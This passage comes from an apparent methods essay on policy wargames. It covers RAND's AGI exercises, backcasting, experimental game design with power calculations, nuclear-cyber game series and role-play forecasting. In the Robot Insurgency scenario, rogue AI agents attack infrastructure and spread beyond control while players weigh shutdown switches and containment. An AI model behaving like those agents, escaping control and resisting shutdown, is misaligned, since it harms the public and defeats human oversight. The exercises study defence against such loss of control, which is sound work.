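Two players can recommend the same action for different reasons, and each reason may require a different fix to the plan. In Robot Insurgency, a notetaker therefore wrote down the questions players struggled with and the capabilities they asked for or implied they needed.

RAND's Two Moonshots scenario shows how much the reasons can add. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. In the first turn, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

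Players disagreed about how aggressively to respond. Some thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted to act fast even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also meant different things by "AGI", which affected how much time they thought they had. If the notes had covered only their recommendations and not the reasons for them, the dispute would have looked like an ordinary argument about China policy. Officials could discuss the definition of AGI and the advantage of reaching it first before any crisis, and they would probably do it better without a deadline.

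Requiring a written product is a simple way to record a group's reasons. Millot and colleagues had each group end every step with a decision memo to the president. Writing the memo takes time away from discussion, but a group that has to justify its advice can't easily hide that its members agreed for incompatible reasons.

### What the players of Robot Insurgency ran into

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

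Players in every run wanted a faster way to attribute attacks, which is unsurprising because RAND had written a first turn in which nobody knew who was responsible. Molander and colleagues had warned three decades earlier that the United States might not know who was attacking it, or even that an attack was under way. The more useful finding is that a government that mistook a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese one could make an enemy of the country whose help it most needed.

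This failure is more worrying because players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. In the first days of such a crisis, they would be least sure whom to blame and would also strongly fear another attack. The players did identify some measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

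The second demand was for targeted shutdown. All four groups wanted to switch off systems that the attackers might use, but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In 1995, players facing network attacks had broadly agreed that shutting down a whole infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some had doubted that it was even possible in a crisis. The later groups wanted a more selective shutdown, but had much the same doubt about whether it was feasible.

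Players also wanted a plan prepared before the crisis. They thought the United States had neither worked out how to find, track and turn off compromised machines nor built the capabilities to do it.

In the second turn, all four groups' responses relied on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society, but only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks needed for this. It was one of the best observations, and RAND included it in its findings even though the other groups had missed it. Anyone can check the point outside the game by asking which emergency communications would still work if the ordinary networks were down.

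Other conclusions depend much more on the script. Many players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but RAND had chosen the extent of the spread. If the agents had been in three data centres, the players might well have been more hopeful. The scenario also begins with AI agents already out of control, so the four runs provide no evidence about how likely a loss of control is.

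Players may still leave a game more worried about the threat than when they arrived. Molander and colleagues observed that groups in the 1995 exercises almost invariably came to see the threat as more serious during play. The players may have learned something true about the country's networks, but they may also have been reacting to hours spent inside a crisis written to alarm them, which was one of Levine's worries about games. An organiser who needs players' estimates of a risk should at least collect them before play as well as after.

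### Backcasting

In backcasting, players ask after the crisis has unfolded what someone could have done earlier to prevent or soften it. This step in RAND's method comes from the nuclear exercises. Groups first dealt with a growing crisis ("the day of") and then with the use of nuclear weapons ("the day after"). Finally they moved to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

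Discussing prevention after the crisis works better because players who have just failed to contain it know what they were missing. Players who start with prevention tend to repeat what their organisations already recommend. Backcasting also turns a complaint into something an official can act on. For example, "We couldn't switch off the robots" becomes a question about who should have installed switches, and when.

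Players can also find problems with their own remedies during backcasting, which RAND included in only some runs of its AGI exercises. In two Robot Insurgency runs with backcasting, players worried that security and civil rights could suffer if manufacturers built shutdown switches into many networked products. An attacker might learn to use the switches, or a government might use them to silence people. Some players suggested physical switches, since software controls might not work on a machine that an attacker had already compromised.

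Backcasting biases players toward preparing for the crisis they have just been through. To counter this, the facilitator can ask whether each measure would also have helped in a different crisis, and what its downsides would be if no crisis came. The facilitator can also have players write down their ideas separately before anyone speaks, because otherwise the group may just develop the first suggestion.

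Designers should withhold their own proposals until the players have offered theirs. In the 1995 series, the designers introduced the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures, laws and incentives that would keep the country functioning during an attack. The players liked it, but their approval suggests only that the idea was attractive, not that the exercise revealed a need for it.

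### Coding the notes and comparing scenarios

After several runs, the organiser needs to make the notes comparable by coding them, which means labelling each passage by the kind of problem it describes. A useful entry for a failure records what broke, which assumption turned out to be false, what led to the failure (a decision, an inject or an umpire's ruling), which runs it came up in, and how to check it outside the game. Two people can code the same notes separately and compare their labels to find unclear categories.

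For Robot Insurgency, RAND analysts who had watched the exercises picked out the most important judgements, capabilities and playbooks from the notes. Observers remember the tone of a discussion, which is often missing from notes, but they may also favour the moments that impressed them.

Later studies in the series used a standard template for notes. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Researchers used an internal AI tool to synthesise the findings, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining programmes and unemployment systems could respond. A synthesis is good at showing common themes like this one. Exploration also needs the remarks that only one person made, which a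 synthesis can lose, so the reviewer should look for them in the original notes.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants that used another scenario. An AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In the seven games of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploited American anger about AI and job losses, first with an information campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to establish responsibility quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with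 federal agencies.

RAND has also synthesised 26 games on five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack, energy crises in Europe and Korea, and crises in which people might lose technical control. Another RAND synthesis covers 17 games that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. One scenario, on business and civil society, is in both sets of 26, and the European games may also overlap with other sets, so adding the totals would count some games twice.

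Some needs came up in more than one scenario. Attribution mattered in both Robot Insurgency and the societal warfare games. In Two Moonshots, players had to judge whether a company had reached AGI, as it claimed. After the economic games, RAND recommended that the government learn to evaluate advanced AI systems itself rather than rely on companies' reports. A capability that would help in several crises is a safer investment than one that would help in only one. But RAND wrote all the scenarios and asked many groups about capabilities and playbooks, so some of the agreement may come from the questions.

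### Testing a strategy that already exists

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a wargame on AGI and animal welfare. They wanted to know whether their existing strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly and the world became more hostile. The organisers had adapted the wargame from a tabletop exercise on the race to AGI. They first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then ran it with a new scenario about animals, and revised it again before Warsaw.

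Players took roles that suited their expertise, including governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, funders and the media. They negotiated in character for three hours over four rounds. The scenario began in January 2029, with China using AI to run cheap, intensive farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

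Several familiar tactics failed. Advocates launched mass campaigns against the Chinese farms in Africa, but these had little effect on consumers, who could now buy cheap chicken. An attempted undercover investigation in China also failed. Vegan employees of a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, but once the company had AGI it no longer needed the employees, and the US government ordered their dismissal. Work on welfare standards for the new farms stalled because no law or retailer required anyone to follow them.

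The advocates' own organisations were also vulnerable. The US government took away the tax-exempt status of some groups and foundations, and major funders stopped supporting animal-rights organisations. An early coalition between welfare and rights groups then became essential. The European Union had more success by blocking imports of the Chinese chicken, and China then offered a cage-free version.

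These findings are useful because each concerns a tactic that real organisations use. The organisations can check some of them without another game. They can look at whether past campaigns changed what people bought when the alternative was much cheaper, and ask a lawyer how quickly a government could remove their tax status. The failure of the strike is harder to check because it depends on the assumption that AGI would let a company replace its staff almost at once.

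Both versions of the animal game ended in confrontation between the United States and China, with animal welfare pushed aside. The organisers had built both games on an exercise about an AI race, so this rivalry was to be expected, though one player found it striking. The organisers later thought they should have made players spend more of their moves on animals. Another player left more convinced that the time to influence the future for animals was running out, although the organisers had said that the game was not meant to predict anything.

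The advocates also felt badly unprepared, and one doubted that anybody had worked out a proper strategy beforehand. This makes the failures harder to interpret, since a tactic may have failed because it was weak or because the players improvised it. The organisers could have distinguished these causes more easily if each group had brought two pages on what it planned to do and why it expected that to work.

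### Changing the plan, running again and stopping

After the first few runs, the organiser can fix the plan and test the changes in later runs. Smith and colleagues propose this for Robot Insurgency, suggesting that future runs might give players a way to attribute the attack quickly or include better protection for critical infrastructure. RAND might also ask players to find faults in finished playbooks.

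Rerunning the exercise with the suspected problem fixed tests the players' diagnosis. If a group learns within an hour that an AI agent is responsible and still can't agree on what to do, slow attribution was not the only obstacle, and an agency that had spent its whole budget on speeding it up would not have solved the problem. The fix may also create a new failure. Players who trust a fast attribution system may act more confidently on a wrong answer than they would have with no answer.

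Organisers can test some repairs without another game. Engineers, for example, can find out how long it takes to isolate a data centre by isolating one. The organiser can then save the next run for questions that depend on what people decide. A game designer argues in War on the Rocks that combining games with modelling and exercises produces different kinds of evidence and stronger results.

The time to stop is when new runs bring no new failure modes. To apply this rule, the organiser keeps a list and marks which runs each failure appeared in. Failures that have appeared in only one run give a rough idea of how many remain. If failure *i* arises in a share *q*ᵢ of runs, the expected number of new failures in run *n* + 1 is the sum of *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n*. The expected number that appear exactly once in *n* + 1 runs is (*n* + 1) times the same sum. This gives a simple approximation, which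 ecologists also use when they count species:

expected new failures in the next run ≈ failures seen in only one run / number of runs

If six runs have produced 14 failures and three of them appeared only once, the next run should produce about half a new failure on average, and it is probably worth holding. If 12 runs have produced 20 failures and only one of them appeared just once, the next run should produce less than a tenth of a new failure on average. In Robot Insurgency, at least one important problem, the compromised communications, came from only one of the four groups. By this estimate, a fifth run would have produced at least a quarter of a new problem on average, so RAND had probably not found all the problems in even this one scenario.

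The estimate covers only failures that this kind of group could notice in this scenario. If the list stops growing after five groups of officials, the next group should include engineers from the companies involved, and then the organiser should try a scenario that tests a different assumption. The organiser can stop when those changes reveal no new failures. A very damaging failure that has appeared only once may still justify further runs, because the discovery formula gives little assurance about rare failures.

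The count also depends on how narrowly the analyst defines each type of failure. An analyst who labels every failure "poor coordination" will stop finding new types after two runs.

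## Running games as experiments

Smith and colleagues suggested giving players in future runs of Robot Insurgency a quick way to attribute the attack. If the new groups then agreed on a response more easily than the first four had, the reason could be faster attribution, better players, or a facilitator who had improved with practice. To separate these explanations, the organiser has to run both versions over the same period and assign groups to them at random.

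Organisers run an experimental wargame many times, deliberately varying one condition. It lies between exploring and forecasting because it tests whether that one factor changes what players do. Its main strength is internal validity, meaning that the outcome was due to the cause the designers name.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose an organiser suspects that a verified hotline would make two governments less likely to escalate after an AI incident. The hotline lets each government confirm that it is speaking to the other's official and not to an AI imitating one. The hypothesis is that groups of players with the hotline will escalate in fewer games than groups without it.

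The two versions of the game should differ only in whether players have a hotline. Groups without one should get an equally long briefing on ordinary diplomatic channels, or the organiser may be measuring the effect of extra reading. Players also shouldn't know that the study is about hotlines, because they might use the line just to be helpful.

The organiser then assigns groups to the two versions at random, preferably within each session, so that some officials in Washington and some students in Boston play each version. A group that decides together counts as one observation, whatever its size.

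In an experiment, the script and rules have to stay the same across runs, because changing them partway through starts a new experiment. RAND could refine its questions between runs because it was exploring.

Defining the outcome before anyone plays is just as important. For the hotline, escalation could mean that either government orders a military strike or an attack on the other's data centres. Without a definition, the organiser can search the results for any difference that looks impressive. If players choose from 16 actions in each of two scenarios, the organiser can make 32 comparisons. Even if the hotline had no effect on any of the actions, one or two comparisons would probably pass the usual test of statistical significance.

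The last step is to publish the design and the data so that others can check the analysis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, had to do this for her own series, but she says the only record of a defence department game is usually a summary written for the sponsor.

### Three series of games

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each playing the cabinet of a fictional state. In the first scenario a neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region, and in the second it invaded. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Those in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon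 against them. The third group was in both positions, and the fourth in neither.

No team that was only vulnerable used nuclear weapons, although many scholars had expected vulnerable states to strike first for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. In the second scenario, 21% of the teams that had only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were also vulnerable. No team without the cyber weapon did. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear.

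Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, but all of them had the cyber weapon. If half of all teams had the cyber weapon and it made no difference, the chance of this happening would be roughly one in a thousand. The evidence on nuclear alerts in the first scenario is much weaker. About 40% of teams with the cyber weapon put their forces on alert, compared with 28% of teams without it. In a series of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

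The researchers deliberately made the weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. If even this weapon had changed nothing, they could have ruled out an effect from weaker ones. Since it did change something, someone still has to test whether a realistic weapon would have the same effect.

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) tested whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In its online game, SIGNAL, three players compete for resources and territory over five rounds, and two of them have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, these two players had only large nuclear weapons. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Fixed rules decided every result, so the game needed no umpire.

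Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games under both conditions. Even with 425 games, the data are compatible with a true difference of about eight percentage points in either direction.

Players also knew when the game would end, so a nuclear attack in the last round carried no risk of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, nuclear use fell to about 61% of games without the smaller weapons and 66% of games with them. Chance could easily explain that gap too. Designers can avoid the problem by not telling players which round is the last.

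The result was different when 208 people answered a survey based on similar scenarios. About 33% of those with only large nuclear weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with 64% of those who also had smaller ones. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked without penalty, and those with the smaller weapons apparently had more nuclear options to choose from. When the researchers counted only each person's first choice, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A sponsor who saw only the survey results would have been much more worried about small nuclear weapons than one who saw only the game results.

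In the third series, described in *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked national security practitioners to respond to the downing of an American military aircraft. He randomly varied whether the aircraft was a drone or had a crew. The two versions ran at the same time and were otherwise nearly identical, as he explained in War on the Rocks. According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk he gave, every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, but no team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike. His survey experiment on military officers supported the result.

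Very few games are enough to detect an all-or-nothing effect like this. If all four teams in one condition retaliate and none of the four in the other does, a split that clean would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Most effects that interest AI risk researchers are probably much smaller.

### How many games the hotline needs

Suppose that groups without the hotline escalate in 50% of games and that the hotline would lower this to 20%. The organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's power) and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two frequencies and *p̄* is their average, the number of games needed in each condition is about

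*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With values of 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.35, the formula gives 3.46 / 0.09, or 39 games in each condition and 78 in total. An exact test, which is safer with so few games, would need about 45 in each condition.

Cutting escalation from 50% to 20% would be a very large effect for one hotline. The organiser would need 170 games in each condition to detect a drop from 50% to 35%, and 388 to detect a drop to 40%.

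AI exercises usually have far fewer runs. RAND's studies of single scenarios used four to ten. If an organiser split ten runs evenly, an exact test would detect the drop from 50% to 20% only about 7% of the time. Otherwise, the organiser would find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that hotlines don't help.

RAND has run hundreds of AGI games, so it could run 78, but they would all have to address the same question. The Hoover Institution has come closer to this with a game on AI-enabled weapons in a crisis between the United States and China. The game had drawn about 300 participants over two or three years, or about 60 teams if they were as large as those in the cyber series. Schneider's preliminary finding is that players distrust the AI and want some human control, even where that makes the weapons less effective.

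Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, ran a randomised series of games on AI in early 2023. Players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a crisis with a rival great power, and the researchers varied what the players knew about the rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy. The result is evidence only against effects large enough for the series to detect.

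### What cheaper games buy and cost

Organisers can reach these numbers more easily with fewer players per game. The table shows how many players the 78 observations would require in formats like those above.

| Format | People per observation | People needed for 78 | What the organiser gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group discussion, as in Robot Insurgency | About 12 | About 936 | Little realism, but recruiting is very slow |
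| Small cabinet, as in the cyber series | About 5 | About 390 | An opponent who responds |
| Online game, as in SIGNAL | 3 | 234 | Discussion within a team, and a realistic setting |
| Survey | 1 | 78 | Discussion, opponents and consequences |

Online play also saves time. Lakkaraju and Reddie estimate that SIGNAL takes two to four hours as a board game and 60 to 90 minutes online. The software records every move, so the results don't depend on a notetaker. SIGNAL's developers recruited some players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, which is much quicker than finding an afternoon when 12 officials are free. But players drop out of online games, and the researchers had to discard any game that someone left early. Reddie had told SIGNAL Magazine, which is unrelated to the game, that the goal was thousands of game outcomes, but the analysis included only 425.

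Surveys are the cheapest option, but respondents may not read carefully. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to online players and survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents. Inattention adds noise, so a survey may need more people than the table suggests. A survey is still a good way to test whether people understand the hotline briefing before anyone pays for 78 games.

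An organiser who can run only 20 or 30 games may do better to give up random assignment and vary several assumptions. For its games on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, published in 2023, CSIS ran 24 iterations and systematically changed assumptions such as whether allies would help. This can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and a result that holds under most of the changes is more convincing than one from a single version. But CSIS did not assign players to versions at random, so a difference between two versions could also come from who played them or what the players had learned by then. With so few games per version, the series is better for finding the conditions under which a defence fails than for measuring how much any one condition matters.

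### Control against free play

Many wargamers object that an experiment removes what makes games worth playing. Lytwyn (2017), in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*, argues for free play by experts. A computer model is limited to the responses programmed into it, whereas experts can invent options that the analyst did not foresee. Lytwyn regards gaming as a qualitative method and thinks it risky to attach statistical likelihoods to human decisions. In his view, arguably the most important result of an escalation game is learning where the two sides misunderstood each other's signals.

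The cyber series could not have produced such a misunderstanding, because its teams had no opponent and nobody worked out the consequences of their moves. The researchers left these out so that every team would face exactly the same situation. The series was hardly a game by Schelling's definition, since it had only one centre of decision. SIGNAL does have opponents who can bluff and break alliances, but they act by playing cards the designers wrote.

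In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that wargames offer political scientists unique opportunities to study how people make decisions. They emphasise ecological validity, meaning how closely the setting resembles the one in which people would really decide. They also recommend using archives of old games to develop and test theories, so researchers need not choose between a controlled game and a free one.

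Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, answers the criticism that wargames are rigid by pointing to chess, whose strict rules leave room for great creativity. This answers only part of the criticism, because chess players can find unexpected moves but can't add new pieces, and the AI failures that worry people may involve something the game's designers left out.

In the second scenario of the cyber series, over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon wrote it into their plans anyway. They could do this because the form had space for a written plan as well as a list of actions. This blurred the difference between teams with and without the weapon, but it was one of the best results for exploration because it suggests that people will assume such a weapon exists and works even when nobody has told them so. Some vulnerable teams also planned to let lower commanders or automatic systems launch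 nuclear weapons, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

A fixed list of actions with room for free text lets players invent some of their own moves, with little downside, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a human opponent. If the organiser thinks hotlines matter because governments misread each other, people need to play both governments, even though that doubles the recruiting and makes the games vary more.

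The two kinds of game also work well in sequence. A few free games can suggest that slow communication drives escalation, and an experiment can then test whether a hotline helps. An organiser who starts with the experiment risks using 78 games to test a factor chosen without first watching any play.

### From a measured effect to the world

An effect measured in a game is still not a forecast of what real leaders would do. Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, but only 9% of the teams in the cyber series did so, even in a scenario that put them on the brink of nuclear war. SIGNAL's players were competing for points in an abstract world, while many of the cyber teams wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war.

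The difference between two conditions may carry over to the real world better than either frequency, because some quirks of the game affect both conditions equally. But the size of the difference can still change. If real governments would escalate in only 5% of such crises, a hotline could not lower the risk by 30 percentage points. If it reduced escalation by the same proportion as in the game, the risk would fall from 5% to 2%. Even that reduction depends on external validity, which is whether the game's results hold in the real world. Real officials might not answer the line or might not trust the verification.

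Evidence from outside the game can help check its results. Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. The contrast fits the results of his experiment, although two incidents can differ in many ways besides the presence of a crew.

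Even if the effect is real, it covers only one step toward war. According to Boston University, Lin-Greenberg also argues that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations because no crew is at risk. If drones halved the chance that a shootdown escalates but tripled the number of shootdowns, escalations would rise by 50%.

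## Using role-play to forecast, and how well it has done

An experimental wargame can show that a hotline makes players less likely to escalate, but it doesn't predict what two particular governments will do. The strongest evidence for using games to predict comes from Kesten Green, a researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting scholar at the Wharton School, who tested whether acting out a dispute can predict how it ends. They disguised real conflicts, had people play the parties, and compared the players' decisions with those the real parties made.

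### How a role-play forecast works

Role-play forecasting uses the players' decision as the forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, explains why this might be more accurate than expert opinion. Someone who predicts a negotiation alone has to guess one side's offer, the other side's reply, the answer to that reply and so on, with more room for error at each step. A role-player only has to respond to what the others have just done.

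The procedure below combines Armstrong's advice with the steps that Green (2002) followed in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*.

1. The researcher describes the dispute in about a page, changes the names, and lists the decisions that the parties might reach. Someone who knows the real case checks the description.
2. Each player gets one role and reads it before reading about the dispute, because people interpret the same facts differently depending on their role.
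3. The players form groups with one person in each role. For a nurses' pay dispute, Green used two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator.
4. Each group acts out the dispute, in private talks as well as formal meetings. Players can improvise but must stay in character. The nurses and managers had to accept the mediator if they had not agreed within 30 minutes, which imitated the employment law of the time.
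5. When the group reaches a decision or runs out of time, usually within about an hour, each player writes down the decision separately. Players who have not finished write down what they think the group would have decided.
6. The researcher compares the result with the real decision.

Armstrong treats the share of sessions that end in a given outcome as the probability of that outcome. If four out of five sessions end in a strike, the forecast is an 80% chance of a strike. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 28% to 99%. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions, five with one description of the dispute and five with another, and more if the results vary a lot.

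### The scores

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined three new conflicts with five from the earlier work. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. "Chance" is the expected score from picking an option at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
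|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to take over a rival | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
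| Iraq and Syria quarrel over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students using their own judgement, 101 by game theorists and 105 from role-play. Role-play did better than the other methods in every conflict, although most of the players were students with no special knowledge of the disputes. When Green took the most common role-play result as a single forecast, it was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the most common forecast among game theorists.

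Most people would not have expected this result. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, students and mediators, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play. More experience with game theory didn't improve accuracy. Game theorists with under five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with more were right 29% of the time.

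The benefit of role-play seems to come from the interaction between players, as Schelling would have expected, and not just from considering each party's point of view. The study *Role Thinking* tested this by asking people to think through how each party would see a conflict, without acting it out. Across nine conflicts, 27 naval postgraduates were right 31% of the time and 103 students 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

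A role-play forecast can be useful even when its most likely outcome is wrong. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. Unaided judgement put the chance that the contract would be cancelled at 12%, while role-play put it at 42%. Both methods made an agreement more likely than not, but the parties cancelled the contract. Someone who saw the 42% would have had good reason to prepare for a cancellation.

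### How far to trust the scores

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges. The 105 forecasts don't make up for this, because groups that act out the same dispute are not independent tests of the method. If the eight conflicts are a random sample of similar disputes, the 95% confidence interval for role-play's average accuracy is about 45% to 79%, which is still well above chance.

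But the conflicts were not a random sample. Armstrong warns that researchers who look for past cases may choose ones with surprising endings, which makes ordinary judgement look bad. Both researchers checked for this by comparing easy conflicts with hard ones, and role-play reduced errors by about half in each group. This check can't rule out the bias, because the easy and hard conflicts came from the same selection.

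In three of the eight conflicts, students using their own judgement did much worse than chance, as we would expect if those endings were surprising. In the other five, students averaged 43% accuracy and role-players 66%, so the advantage of role-play is smaller without those three conflicts but still large.

The list of possible decisions is a more serious problem. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute had ended, so they could include something like the real outcome. A forecaster working on a live dispute cannot do this. Even with these lists, scoring was sometimes hard. Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched the real decision, and for three of the conflicts most of them thought no option matched fully.

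Some scoring choices also came after the results. Green's first study had a sixth conflict, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a harmful product. Game theorists did better than role-players on this case, and Armstrong then excluded it because the board never met the consumers whose interests were at stake. His reason is sensible and follows from his earlier advice to use role-play for interactions. But the exclusion cut the game theorists' average from 37% to 28%, and the role-players' only from 64% to 61%.

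The comparison with game theory is also weaker than it sounds. Green invited 558 game theorists to take part in the first study, and only 21 returned a forecast. He had no evidence that they built formal models, so he tested how well game theorists forecast from a page of text in a short time. He also did not compare role-play with forecasters selected for their past accuracy, who would be the natural alternative for a sponsor today.

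Most of the evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who both favour the method. Armstrong discloses that, with the editor's permission, he promised to accept Green's first paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He did this because he expected reviewers to reject its surprising results. He also invited people who believe in game theory to repeat the tests. Such replications would be the best way to settle doubts about the evidence.

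### Which AI questions resemble these conflicts

According to Armstrong, role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. Adding parties makes it harder to match the real situation. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict whom an American political party would nominate for president. They were right 13 times out of 18 through 1984. In the 12 contests that also had polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times, so the elaborate role-play offered no advantage over polling.

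The next table applies the conditions of the tests to some invented AI questions.

| Condition in the tests | A question that meets it | A question that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A few parties with known aims | Will a government and one AI company agree on inspections? | How will dozens of governments and companies respond to a runaway AI? |
| A short list of possible decisions | Will the company sign, refuse or ask for a delay? | What will the first major AI disaster be? |
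| A dispute that has already begun | How will talks due next month end? | How would leaders handle a crisis that may never come? |
| People make the decisions | Will a board dismiss its chief executive over a safety dispute? | What will an AI agent do after it escapes? |

The middle column fits many decisions that affect AI risk, such as those made in negotiations over export controls, strikes by researchers, and disputes between a regulator and a company, so role-play is worth trying on them. These decisions also involve large changes, where Armstrong expects expert opinion to be weakest.

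The questions that worry people most tend to be in the last column. Someone playing an escaped AI acts on their own theory of what such a system would want, and a hundred sessions could repeat the same mistake. Nobody has scored role-play on questions like these, so the 62% doesn't apply to them.

When a role-play is about a live question, players may also act out what commentators expect to happen. People who play the US government and a famous AI company, for example, have probably read such predictions. Green could avoid this problem because his players didn't know how their disputes had ended, and hardly any recognised them. The organiser can change the names and details, but it is hard to disguise a dispute that is in the news every day.

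### An early sceptic

Before these scores existed, Brewer (1974) reviewed forecasting with games in *Gaming*, a paper for RAND, and considered it a minor use of them. He thought games could show how events might interact and which outcomes were plausible, but generally could not identify the single most likely outcome, with its date and size.

Part of Brewer's reasoning was that games simplify in ways that distort a forecast. Players often use resources more efficiently, and change them faster, than real institutions do. Designers also tend to treat the two sides as mirror images. His example was a proposal for both superpowers to withdraw troops from central Europe. A Soviet division leaving Poland would only need to cross a border, while an American division leaving West Germany would end up about 4,000 miles away.

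Green's results partly answer this objection, because they show that role-players can often pick the right decision from a short list, which is more than Brewer expected from games. But Green did not ask them for dates or magnitudes, and an AI forecast often needs both.

Brewer's most useful proposal was to compare old games with what later happened. If the same assumption about an opponent kept producing wrong results, designers could stop using it. He admitted that his own review of past games had been unsystematic. Without a systematic review, people mostly hear about the games that turned out to be right.

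### The Naval War College and Sigma games

Nimitz's remark that only the kamikazes came as a surprise is probably the most famous claim of this kind. He made it in the 1960s, long after the Pacific war had ended, and explained that so many people had played the war in so many different ways that little was left to surprise them. This is an excellent result for exploration, but it isn't a forecast, because games that cover most of the possible outcomes will usually include the real one without identifying it in advance.

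To score the college's games as forecasts, we would need to know what the players thought most likely before the war, and how often the games diverged from the war. The claim is also too generous, because the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the Navy, as did the range of the torpedoes Japanese ships fired in the night battles around the Solomon Islands. The games did affect planning, though. Playing the campaign repeatedly convinced officers that the fleet could not rush straight across the Pacific and would need to seize bases on the way.

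The Sigma games on Vietnam have a better claim to having forecast events, because the organisers wrote down their conclusions at the time. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, quote the lesson of the 1962 game, that American troops sent into such a conflict "will be there for some time". In 1964, the director of a game wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any bombing South Vietnam could deliver and still keep up the pressure. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2024), Schneider says the first game of 1964 ended in a war lasting years, with more than 500,000 American soldiers in Southeast Asia. The real number passed 500,000 in 1968.

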